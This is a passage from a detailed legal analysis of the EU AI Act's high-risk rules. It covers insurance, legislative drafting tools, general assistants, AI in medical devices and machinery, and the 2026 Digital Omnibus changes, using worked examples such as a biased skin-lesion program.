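The opinion addresses proxy discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral fact stands in for a protected one. EIOPA cites Commission guidance on sex discrimination in insurance, under which an insurer may charge more for a car with a powerful engine, even if men drive more of them, because the engine affects the risk. The insurer may not base motor premiums on the driver's height or weight. Under the opinion, customers should also be able to ask how an AI system influenced a decision that materially affects them, and to complain through the insurer's ordinary procedure.

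This answers much of the claim that there is a regulatory gap. There is a law, an authority and a way to complain, and EIOPA's opinion sets out the duty to look for bias in fair detail. The opinion also covers health insurance claims software, which the Commission leaves off the high-risk list. It uses the Act's definition of AI, so it doesn't cover regression models that fall outside that definition, but the insurance laws behind it require proper governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

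The duty is less strict than the Act's, though. EIOPA stresses that its opinion sets no new requirements, so its effect depends on how firmly each national supervisor interprets the older law. Insurers should make "reasonable efforts" to remove biases from their data. They also choose their own fairness measures, and EIOPA warns that some of these conflict with the insurance principle that customers with the same risk pay the same price. A motor insurer could pass one measure and fail another without breaking any rule. In August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to examine what supervisors have done. Until then it will be hard to tell whether the opinion has changed any prices.

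### Software that drafts laws

The legal scholars Nicoletta Rangone and Luca Megale have pointed out that the list omits AI that helps write laws and regulations. A ministry might use it to summarise thousands of replies to a public consultation, estimate a rule's effects or write its first draft. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a water-meter ordinance that ChatGPT had written, and most councillors learned this only afterwards.

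Under Annex III, software is high-risk if it helps a court interpret the law or apply it to the facts of a case, or if it is meant to influence how people vote. The annex includes nothing about the work of a parliament or a ministry. An AI system is therefore high-risk when a judge uses it to draft a decision in one billing dispute, but not when a ministry uses it to draft the rule that will decide every such dispute.

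The likely harms are also easy to miss. If an AI summary of consultation replies dropped unusual objections, the final text would not show the omission, and the people who sent them would have no way of knowing. Article 50 requires disclosure of some AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry would nearly always meet that condition.

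The legislature had a reasonable case for leaving out AI used in drafting laws. A law passes through officials, ministers, committees and a vote, and courts can strike it down afterwards. It affects no individual until somebody applies it, and the Act covers that step if the authority uses AI to decide on benefits or asylum. The filter would often exempt drafting tools anyway, because checking spelling or searching old statutes is procedural or preparatory.

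That argument is good for drafting but weaker for consultation summaries, because the later checks cover only what reaches the officials. A minister can't weigh an objection that the software left out. No one has a duty to look for this harm, and the people whose responses were left out probably have no realistic remedy.

### General assistants and agents

All three cases involve a system with a fairly definite purpose. Much of the AI that people use now has no such purpose, and a provider could try to stay outside Annex III by never mentioning a listed use. The general part of the Commission's draft prevents this. If a provider presents a system as broadly usable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the listed uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The whole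 system is then high-risk.

A provider can't avoid high-risk classification just by prohibiting a use in its terms of service. Suppose a company sells an office assistant "for every team" and shows it ranking job applicants in a promotional video, but its terms forbid use in recruitment. The system would be high-risk, because the company advertises a use that its terms prohibit. To stay out of the high-risk category, a provider has to state the limits clearly in all its materials.

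The Commission uses foreseeability to help decide what a provider intended. This is the best answer to the claim that general-purpose AI escapes the list, and it would put many popular assistants in the high-risk class. Providers can object that this reading fits the text of the Act poorly, because Article 3 separates the intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, and the Commission repeats that distinction two paragraphs before it relies on foreseeability. The Commission could reply that a company that advertises a tool for everything cannot easily call a listed use misuse. That reply seems right for a system with no stated limits, but less clearly so for one whose limits are inconsistent.

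Campaigners for wider protection worry instead that a careful provider can state the exclusions in all its materials and still leave its customers to ignore them. An employer who then uses the assistant to rank applicants takes over the provider's duties, but may lack the documents and technical access to carry them out.

Under the rule, a general assistant that people use for company could be high-risk because it can also sort CVs, and its provider would then arguably have to consider risks to users' mental health. But an app sold purely for companionship would not be high-risk. The rule widens what counts as a system's purpose without adding to the list of uses, so harm from an unlisted use is covered only if the same system also has a listed one.

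The Commission takes a similar approach to systems made of several parts, including AI agents, which carry out linked actions with little supervision. If the parts together influence a decision about a person in a listed use, they count as one high-risk system, even if each part alone would be exempt under the filter. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool for judges groups similar cases, finds earlier decisions and suggests passages for the ruling. The grouping software could be exempt as preparatory work on its own, but not when it is combined with the other parts.

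This stops a provider from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking pieces. It works less well when nobody designed the combined system. If a landlord connects one company's agent to another company's database and a third company's scoring tool, no single provider has stated a purpose for the combination. The landlord may have become a provider without knowing it. The Commission says that whether there are one or two systems must be assessed case by case.

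These rules could still change. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026, a month longer than planned, and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). It did not appear to have done so by early December.

### Whether the list should be closed

The legal scholar Martin Ebers has criticised the Act's closed categories as both too broad and too narrow. On this view, a truly risk-based law would consider how likely and how serious the harm from a particular system is, as well as whether its purpose matches an entry on the list.

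The Commission's own examples support the criticism that the high-risk list is both too wide and too narrow. The list includes a smartwatch that tells only its wearer how they feel, and a camera system that measures players' excitement to improve a video game. Some of these may qualify for the exemption, but a provider can't qualify just by showing that its product is harmless, because the four conditions concern the kind of task and a system that profiles people can't be exempt. Yet the list omits the software that decides whether a health insurer pays for treatment.

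An open rule, such as "any system that poses a significant risk", would in principle cover that software. But the provider would have to estimate the risk at the time of sale. Providers like those FRA interviewed would be assessing harms they hadn't thought about, and a provider that wanted a low estimate would have room to argue for one. With a closed list, a small company can classify its system without hiring a risk analyst, an authority can dispute the classification by citing the text, and a system has the same class in every EU country.

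The closed list is probably the better default for that reason, but its advantage shrinks as the text needs more interpretation. A list that takes 150 pages of examples to apply has lost some of its simplicity. It also has to keep up with new products, and the Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas. It could add motor insurance under essential services, but companion chatbots don't clearly fit any of the eight.

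## Fundamental rights harms from AI inside certified products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system can also become high-risk because of the product it belongs to. From August 2028, some products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment, will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as their sector's own rules.

Product safety law mainly aims to stop products from injuring people or damaging property, but AI in a certified product can violate people's rights without injuring anyone. A toy might record a child's conversations, or a medical program might work less well for one ethnic group. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but it covers such harms only in products that are dangerous for some other reason.

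### The conditions for entry

An AI system is high-risk by this route only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Neither condition mentions fundamental rights. In its draft guidelines on Article 6(1), the Commission calls the classification "safety-based" and wants it to cover only AI that affects the safety of products.

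In July 2026 the European Union rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI that serves only convenience, performance, automation or quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)).

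The Commission wrote its draft guidelines before this change, but one of its examples still applies. AI that makes a gas boiler burn fuel more efficiently doesn't serve a safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. An AI system that only learns a household's habits and schedules the heating around them isn't a safety component, because the Commission expects a fault to cause at most a cold house or a higher bill.

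Under the other new rule, Article 6(1c), an outside assessment doesn't count toward high-risk status if the product needs it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The article's examples are radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference, but the wording also covers privacy. EU radio equipment law currently requires some internet-connected devices to protect their users' personal data, and a maker that doesn't fully follow the official standards must have a notified body check this. A smart speaker that goes to a notified body only for that reason doesn't become high-risk.

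The Commission's draft excluded from the safety-component test only interests "that go beyond health, safety and fundamental rights", so a provider could have inferred that rights still counted. The adopted text names only health, safety and property. The old definition also named only these three, so the new one mostly removed doubt. Article 6(1c) made a bigger change, because the original Article 6(1) required an outside assessment without specifying the reason for it.

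### Product features that threaten only rights

This leaves out some serious harms. If the heating scheduler's maker exposes its record of a household's habits, other people could learn when the residents sleep, when they pray and when the house is empty, but nobody's safety depended on the AI. The Commission's draft also excludes reputational harm and purely financial loss from the dangers that count. It includes psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary activities, so a product that seriously damaged its user's mental health could qualify.

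Medical software in Class I, the lowest class, falls outside for a different reason. Device law classifies products by the danger they pose to patients, and makers can generally certify Class I software without a notified body. Most diagnostic software is in a higher class, but EU device regulators have given as an example of Class I an app that helps a woman conceive by predicting ovulation from her temperature and period dates.

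Suppose a company builds such an app with AI and trains it mostly on data from white women with regular cycles, so its predictions are worse for everyone else. The app is a regulated product, but no outside body has to assess it, so the AI Act doesn't classify it as high-risk or require the company to examine its data for bias. Device law still requires a clinical evaluation, which the company carries out itself. If the company added a feature that diagnosed dangerous pregnancies, the app would move to a higher device class and the company would have to examine its data for bias. Women who get worse predictions therefore have this protection only if the app also poses a greater medical risk.

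The case for this limit is convincing for privacy. If every feature that affected privacy made a product high-risk, a thermostat would need much the same paperwork as a heart monitor, even though the GDPR already governs the thermostat's records and data protection authorities enforce it. The case is weaker for unequal performance, because it is disputed whether the GDPR requires a company to test for that.

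### A skin-lesion program in a public hospital

The AI Act does much more when a product is classed as high-risk. One example is a program that sorts photographs of skin lesions into possible cancer or no urgent review. A missed melanoma can kill, so device law puts the program in a class that requires assessment by a notified body, and the AI Act will treat it as high-risk from August 2028. In this example, a public hospital in the EU buys the program, and it misses more cancers in patients with darker skin.

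The provider's duties explicitly cover fundamental rights. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the amended Act, Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 10 requires it to examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to look for gaps in the data and work out how to fill them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used.

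As with DERM, evidence on darker skin is often thin. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a small sample can hide.

| | Cancers in the test | Cancers found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 980 | 931 | 95% |
| Darker skin | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 948 | 94.8% |

The program misses 15% of cancers in darker skin and 5% in lighter skin, but the gap barely changes the overall detection rate. The program would still meet a regulator's requirement to find 90% of all cancers. The 85% detection rate in darker skin is also very uncertain because it comes from only 20 cancers, of which the program found 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%, so the maker could truthfully report that the test found no statistically significant difference. To have a good chance of detecting a gap of this size, the test would need more than 50 cancers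 in darker skin.

Under Article 10 the maker can't stop there, because 20 cases is the kind of data gap it has to identify. The new Article 4a lets the maker process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, when it can't find and correct bias any other way. The hospital may use the same rule to check the program on its own patients, but doesn't have to. If it does, it can't pass the sensitive records to other parties, so the maker couldn't pool them with other hospitals' records on that basis.

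A maker could comply more cheaply by stating in the instructions that the program is only for patients with lighter skin. The data would then represent the intended patients, and the program would be safe for them. The maker would still have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a busy clinic photographing everyone. But if the clinic follows the instructions, patients with darker skin wait longer for a dermatologist while others get an answer at once. A notified body concerned with safety might well prefer the restricted label, although it would deny these patients the program rather than make it more accurate for them.

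The hospital must assign trained staff to oversee the program, monitor it and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. The Act also requires providers to design for people's tendency to over-rely on machines. But if the program wrongly sorts a lesion into "no urgent review", a doctor might not look at it soon enough to notice the mistake. Doctors see false alarms every day but learn of missed cancers months later, if at all. The Act requires the instructions to give the program's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so the hospital may not know to be more careful with some patients.

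### The duties that stop at Annex III

Other protections depend on how a system became high-risk. The Commission's online edition of the Act has the relevant provisions on its pages *Article 27*, *Article 86*, *Article 49* and *Article 26*. The table shows which duties would apply to the skin-lesion program from August 2028.

| Duty | Article | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for risks to fundamental rights and reduce them | 9 | Yes | Covers every high-risk system in Section A |
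| Examine the data for bias | 10 | Yes | Covers every high-risk system in Section A |
| Make human oversight possible, and provide it | 14 and 26(2) | Yes | Covers every high-risk system in Section A |
| Report serious incidents | 73 | In part | For medical devices, only breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights |
| Give rights authorities access to documents | 77 | Yes | The 2026 text has no limit to Annex III |
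| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before use | 27 | No | Only for systems "referred to in Article 6(2)", which means Annex III |
| Explain a decision to the person affected | 86 | No | Only for systems "listed in Annex III" |
| Register the system, and its use by public bodies | 49 | No | Only for systems "listed in Annex III" |
| Tell people that the system helps decide about them | 26(11) | No | Only for systems "referred to in Annex III" |

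The missing impact assessment matters most because Article 9 requires the provider to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider can collect more photographs of dark skin, but it can't control where the hospital uses the program. Suppose the hospital replaces dermatologists with it in two poor districts and keeps them everywhere else. Where Article 27 applies, a public body must describe who is likely to be affected by a system, the specific risks to them and what it will do if those risks occur, and then send the results to the market surveillance authority. This assessment would be the natural place to notice the problem, but the hospital doesn't have to do one for this program.

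The limit doesn't seem to mean that hospitals raise no rights issues, since the Commission's page *Recital 96* gives health care as an example of the public services that motivate the duty. The hospital must also do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR if it processes health data on a large scale, and Article 26(9) requires it to use the maker's information in that assessment. The assessment covers some of the same issues, though perhaps not discrimination.

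A country could close this gap itself. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for deployers, which national authorities may exceed, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. If that is right, a health ministry could require its hospitals to do a fundamental rights impact assessment for every high-risk medical device, but could not add to the manufacturer's duties.

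The missing right to an explanation matters less, at least when a machine makes the decision alone. The GDPR already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, says the Article 86 right "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR's.

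For the skin-lesion program, this could oddly give white patients a stronger EU right to an explanation than patients with darker skin. If a hospital in the EU copied NICE's precaution for DERM and had a health professional review the cases of patients with darker skin, the program alone would decide about white patients, who could rely on the GDPR right to an explanation. A doctor would decide about the others, so that right might not apply unless the doctor relied heavily on the program's result, and Article 86 wouldn't apply either. National medical law may still require the doctor to explain the decision.

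Other rules also partly make up for the loss of registration and notice. Device law has its own public database, EUDAMED, and requires makers of Class III devices to publish a summary of their safety and clinical performance. These sources describe the product but not which hospitals use it. Article 49, by contrast, requires a public hospital to register its own use of a system listed in Annex III. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the AI Act database, the Commission confirms that deployers register only listed systems, and only if they are public bodies or act for one.

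The GDPR requires the hospital to tell patients what it does with their data, but doesn't clearly require it to mention AI that only assists a doctor. Article 26(7) of the AI Act, which isn't limited to Annex III systems, requires employers to tell workers before they become subject to a high-risk system at the workplace. The hospital may therefore have to tell its dermatologists about the program but not its patients.

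### When a product is also a listed use

Annex III lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, and such a program may also be a medical device that a notified body must assess. Under the amended Article 43(3), the provider then follows the conformity assessment procedure in the product law. Providers otherwise check their own systems for most Annex III uses, so a triage program that is also a medical device gets a stricter check than one that isn't.

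Article 43(3) only determines the procedure. The triage program is still on the list, so the public hospital must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register its use and tell patients about it, and patients can ask for an explanation. The hospital has to do none of this for patients whose lesions the other program sorts. It is hard to see a principle behind the difference, since a melanoma patient who is wrongly reassured can also die, even if triage is more urgent.

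The European Union didn't specify when the high-risk duties start for systems covered by both Annex I and Annex III. The duties start eight months earlier under Annex III. The natural reading is that the earlier date applies, because a triage program is high-risk under Annex III even if Annex I also covers it. But makers can argue that the product rules they have to follow will not be ready until August 2028.

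### Reporting a breach and investigating it

If a patient dies because the program missed a melanoma, the maker must report the death under device law, not the AI Act. To avoid duplicate reports, the amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 73* limits AI Act reports on medical devices to infringements of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". Each country chooses an authority to receive these reports. The maker must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, and the authority must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

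The AI Act therefore requires a report of the discrimination, and device law requires a report of the death. This division is sensible in principle, but it depends on someone recognising the discrimination. Each missed cancer looks like an ordinary error, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares error rates by skin tone, which the hospital has no duty to do.

It is also unclear whether a constant weakness counts as an incident. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A program that has always performed worse on dark skin, and whose maker recorded this in the technical documents, arguably hasn't deviated from anything. The weakness probably still counts, because nobody planned for the program to miss cancers, but a maker that wanted to avoid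 reporting could argue otherwise.

The maker must also decide whether the difference breaks the law. EU law bans racial and ethnic discrimination in health care, including indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. This ban would probably cover the skin-lesion program. A similar program that was worse for older patients would be harder to classify, because the EU's equality directives cover age only at work. Article 10 requires the maker to look for both biases before the sale, but the maker may have to report only the racial bias afterwards.

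Authorities can also investigate without a report. The original Article 77 gave bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents only for systems in Annex III. The European Union removed that limit in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which extended few other rights protections to products. If an equality body needs a document about a product, the market surveillance authority must now supply it without undue delay, in accessible language and a machine-readable format, and must get it from the maker or the hospital if necessary.

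For the skin-lesion program, an equality body could obtain the maker's risk file, bias checks on the data and test results. If these weren't enough to establish a breach, it could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The equality body could therefore find the unequal error rate even if neither the maker nor the hospital had looked for it. It couldn't obtain an impact assessment from the hospital unless the hospital had chosen to write one.

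Under the four-part test, the main thing still missing for the skin-lesion program is a duty to look for harm that the hospital's own decisions cause and the maker can't design away.

### Whether notified bodies can judge rights

All of this relies heavily on notified bodies, which are supposed to catch makers' mistakes before products are sold. They have decades of experience with burns, electric shocks and clinical trials. But there is little direct evidence of how well they would handle discrimination, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't yet apply and no notified body has had to enforce them.

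The Act's text gives reason to doubt that notified bodies will have expertise in fundamental rights. Article 31(11) requires them to have technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but it doesn't mention fundamental rights. Article 28(7) does list the supervision of fundamental rights among the fields in which staff at the national authorities that appoint notified bodies should have expertise, where applicable. An authority may therefore have to understand rights better than the body it appoints. A defender of the system can reply that the high-risk requirements cover risks to rights, so anyone who knows them must know something about rights.

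The new Annex XIV lists 22 codes that define what a notified body may assess. Eleven refer to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system and eight to technologies, such as generative AI or systems that process images. A body can thus show that it understands medical devices and image recognition, but no code covers competence in discrimination or privacy.

Notified bodies that already work under a Section A law can assess AI for now, if the authorities have checked their independence and AI competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The interim arrangement avoids a shortage of assessors, but the first assessments will mostly come from people whose experience is in product safety. They assess what the makers give them, and none of the providers and deployers FRA interviewed had examined risks to fundamental rights in a structured way.

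Technical standards could compensate for much of this. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and a notified body can check the maker's work against the standard without having to decide what equality means. But the standards are late. The European Union's amendments now also require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.

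Makers of products with high-risk AI can certify those products themselves only if they have applied standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. A standard that covered accuracy and cybersecurity but not risks to rights wouldn't be enough. Until suitable standards exist, more products will need to go through a notified body.

The way a standard defines harm can easily hide unequal treatment. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. The AI Act lets makers combine its risk management with their existing process, so a maker that simply added AI to its ISO 14971 file could overlook rights altogether.

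The standard for pulse oximeters has a different weakness, in that it limits the size of errors but doesn't compare them between groups. The root mean square error, a kind of average of the differences between the device's readings and blood samples, can be at most 4 percentage points. For an oximeter with an average bias *b* and a random spread *s*, this error is √(*b*² + *s*²). If an oximeter reads 1.5 points too high for darker skin, the largest such difference that Martin and colleagues found, and has a spread of 3 points, its error is about 3.4 points. It would pass even if everyone in the test had darker skin.

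Supporters of the product approach can fairly reply that product law has always involved value judgements. Notified bodies already judge, without a formula, whether a drug pump's benefits justify its risks. EU lift law addresses equality by requiring that passenger lifts, if large enough, not obstruct access for disabled people. The radio equipment rules on personal data concern privacy, and the MDCG guidance expects clinical data to reflect patients' race and ethnicity.

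These examples show that assessors can protect rights, but in the lift and radio cases the legislature had first turned the right into a product requirement. An engineer can check whether a wheelchair fits through a lift door. A standard could likewise require makers of the skin-lesion program to test it on a minimum number of cancers in each skin type and publish the share it finds, which a notified body could easily check. A notified body is much less suited to deciding whether shorter waits for everyone justify a remaining difference of three percentage points between skin types. That is a legal question about indirect discrimination, which courts normally answer after hearing from the people affected, and the conformity assessment includes no such hearing.

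A notified body is probably able to check that a maker has looked for unequal performance, but not well placed to judge how much is acceptable. Article 9 leaves that judgement largely to the maker, which sets the metrics and thresholds before testing.

The Commission may also limit the duties themselves. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where product laws in Section A already give protection equivalent to the AI Act's, so that it can limit some of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for those products. These articles include the duty to examine data for bias, but the Commission must not reduce the overall level of protection. For medical devices, it will have to decide whether requiring representative clinical data protects patients as effectively as requiring an explicit search for discrimination. That decision could matter less if the EU adopts a separate proposal to move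 medical devices to Section B.

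## Cars, aircraft and machinery: products left to their own sector's law

AI in a Section B product, such as a car, train, aircraft or machine, can still be high-risk, but the label has few consequences there. If AI is high-risk because of its place in one of these products, Article 2(2) leaves only these parts of the AI Act in force:

- Article 6(1), which puts the system in the high-risk class
- Article 60a, added in 2026, under which a country may let makers test such products in real conditions, for example on public roads
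- Articles 102 to 109, which amend the sector laws
- Article 110, which adds the Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective lawsuits
- Article 111, on systems already on the market, and Article 112, on reviews of the Act

The rules on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under an authority's supervision, apply only once the sector's law includes the AI Act's requirements. Nothing on the list requires a carmaker to check its data for bias, or a bus company to have a trained person oversee the AI.

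The sector laws are supposed to make up for this. Articles 102 to 109 instruct the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. But the Commission has no deadline, and it can take a requirement into account and still leave it out. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union expected the sector laws to include the requirements only "in due course". It also added much the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, because the original had missed some of the Commission's powers to make aviation rules.

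Cars and aircraft need official approval before sale, and a car whose automatic brakes don't work shouldn't get it. It is less clear whether anyone has to look for problems specific to AI, such as training data that leave out some of the people on the road. Constantino and van der Linden found the transport rules too unclear to assess, and that still seems fair.

### How machinery moved

The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, from November 2025, left Section A in place. On 18 March 2026, two committees of the European Parliament voted to delete Section A and move every law in it, including those on medical devices, to Section B, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The full Parliament backed the change on 26 March. Before that vote, Parliament's research service gave members a short briefing, *Parliament's emerging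 position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), which covered the change in half a sentence and described it as a lighter regulatory burden.

The campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI medical devices would keep the high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". That accurately describes Section B until the sector's own law imposes comparable obligations.

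The Council, which represents the member states' governments, refused most of the change. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, on the deal of 7 May 2026, Arba Kokalari, who led for Parliament, said that it had wanted to move 12 laws and that the Council had accepted only the one on machinery. Moving machinery was a key German demand, though Kokalari denied that the deal was a concession to Germany alone and said that many European companies had complained. The German occupational safety body KAN writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment was "presented at short notice" and "long remained contentious".

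### What the Commission has to carry over

The Commission has much firmer instructions for machinery than for cars. It must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under a power given by Parliament and the Council. The requirements go into that regulation's Annex III, which lists what a safe machine must do and is separate from the AI Act's Annex III. They must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

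| Part of the AI Act | What it requires | Must the Commission carry it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 | Risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight and the other technical requirements | Yes |
| Article 17 | A quality management system at the maker | Yes |
| Article 19 | The maker keeps the logs it controls | Yes |
| Articles 72 and 73 | The maker monitors the system after the sale and reports serious incidents | Yes |
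| Article 26 | The organisation using the system oversees it, monitors it and informs its workers | No |
| Article 50 | Disclosure duties for some kinds of AI | No |
| Article 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get the documents | No |

Everything on the "yes" side concerns the maker. The biggest loss is Article 26, under which a warehouse that bought forklifts with AI braking would have had to assign trained people to oversee the AI, suspend it if it seemed dangerous, and tell the drivers and their representatives about it beforehand. The Machinery Regulation deals mainly with the companies that make and sell machines, so it has no obvious place for duties on the warehouse. (The loss doesn't extend to Article 27, because that impact assessment never applied to AI that is high-risk only through its product.)

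Workplace safety law covers part of this gap. The EU's framework directive on health and safety at work (89/391/EEC) requires employers to assess the dangers of their equipment, inform workers about them and consult workers on the safety consequences of new technology. Drivers should therefore learn that an automatic brake can fail to detect someone. But the directive is about danger, so if the same system also records how each person drives, drivers depend on the GDPR and national labour law to find out.

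### Bias and privacy as "health and safety requirements"

The Omnibus requires the Commission to add "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so the narrower wording could matter.

Suppose a robot arm uses a camera to stop when a person comes close. If the camera often fails to recognise wheelchair users, they may get hurt, so a requirement to test for that bias is clearly about safety. If the camera is instead overcautious and stops the arm for several seconds whenever a worker with a walking frame passes, nobody is hurt, but the worker finishes fewer pieces and earns less. Article 10 of the AI Act covers bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, so it would require the manufacturer to look for this bias too, but a health and safety requirement probably would not.

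The Commission has grounds for including such cases. It must reflect the relevant requirements of Section 2, which contains Article 10, and take the AI Act's objectives into account. But the word "relevant" gives it some choice, and a manufacturer could argue in court that a power to add health and safety requirements doesn't cover rules about discrimination or privacy. The Commission's safest course is probably to copy Article 10's duty to examine data for bias in full, since a manufacturer looking for dangerous bias would almost certainly also find bias that discriminates without endangering anyone. Privacy is harder to include. If the robot's camera stores workers' faces, nobody is in physical danger, and the problem would have to be handled under the GDPR.

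### The trade unions' two-year gap

Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the move leaves workers in a "two-year limbo". They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and the system keeps no record that would explain why.

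If machinery had stayed in Section A, its high-risk duties would also have started on 2 August 2028, as they will for toys and lifts, so the dates are not evidence that the move caused a two-year gap. The maker of a forklift sold in 2027 would have had no high-risk duties under the AI Act either way. Workers did lose a year of protection, because the general postponement delayed the start date for products from August 2027 to August 2028.

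Machinery law also continues to apply in the meantime. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and addresses software, autonomous systems and AI. Ståhl and Romani rightly object that it contains nothing equivalent to the AI Act's duties on data or bias, but those duties don't yet apply to toys either.

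Their worry about 2028 is better founded. The duties for toys start automatically on 2 August 2028, but those for machinery start only if the Commission has adopted a delegated act under the Machinery Regulation. Parliament or the Council can block that act within two months, a period they can extend to four. If the Commission is late or either institution objects, machinery such as forklifts will have no AI-specific requirements, although toys such as talking dolls will.

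Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. They are right, and before the delegated act, machinery law will contain few AI requirements for the standards to explain.

In one respect, the move could make the rules stricter than under Section A. The AI Act exempts types and models already on sale only from its own requirements, and machinery's requirements will come from another law. Unless the Commission writes a similar exemption into the delegated act, newly built forklifts of an old model may have to meet the new requirements.

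### Industry's case

Manufacturers wanted the move because they expected to have to prove the safety of the same machine twice. In its statement *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, welcomes the end of "double conformity assessment" and puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company. The figure is the industry's own, based on a 2025 report from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, an offshoot of an investment firm.

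The figure probably overstates what the move saves. Section A never required two complete assessments, because Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the product's own assessment. Manufacturers may also combine the AI Act's risk and quality management with their existing systems. And the Commission must now put corresponding requirements into machinery law, so a company will still have to check its data, keep logs and monitor its product, and can save only the cost of duplicated work.

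Part of the argument still holds, because two laws mean two sets of definitions and standards, and possibly two authorities that disagree. EUROGIP adds that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess its AI safety component under one law and the complete machine under another. Medical device makers say the same. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer, whose maker must already prove under device law that it works clinically and monitor it after the sale. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check.

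That argument holds for the software's average performance, but it is weaker for bias against particular groups, which device law covers less explicitly. The case for the machinery move is also about simplicity, and nobody has shown that the move makes machines safer.

### Switching off duties one at a time

Products that stayed in Section A got a more limited concession in the new Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit some of their AI Act duties. Two conditions apply:

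1. The product law must provide protection of health, safety or fundamental rights at least equivalent to that of the AI Act duty in question.
2. The limit must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

Lift law, for example, might already require a manufacturer to keep the same technical records. The Commission could then remove the AI Act's record-keeping requirement for lifts but keep its requirement to check data for bias. It can't limit the duties in Article 26, so a building manager or hospital would keep those duties whatever it decides about the manufacturer. Article 2(13) is therefore much safer than Section B, which removes the duties first and relies on the Commission to restore them.

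The word "or" makes the first condition ambiguous. The more natural reading, which the second condition supports, is that the product law must match everything the duty protects. But a manufacturer might argue that equal protection of health is enough to lift a duty that also protects against discrimination.

Summaries of the May deal differ on which kind of act the Commission will use. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* and Arnold & Porter's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) mention implementing acts, whereas Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions delegated acts. The adopted text specifies delegated acts, due by 2 August 2027. The difference matters because Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, but Parliament has no such veto over an implementing act. Here they have three months to block one, or six if they extend the period.

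The Commission will have to make these comparisons a year before the high-risk duties for products start. It will be judging whether product law protects people as well as those duties would, when no manufacturer has yet had to follow them.

### The reform of medical device law

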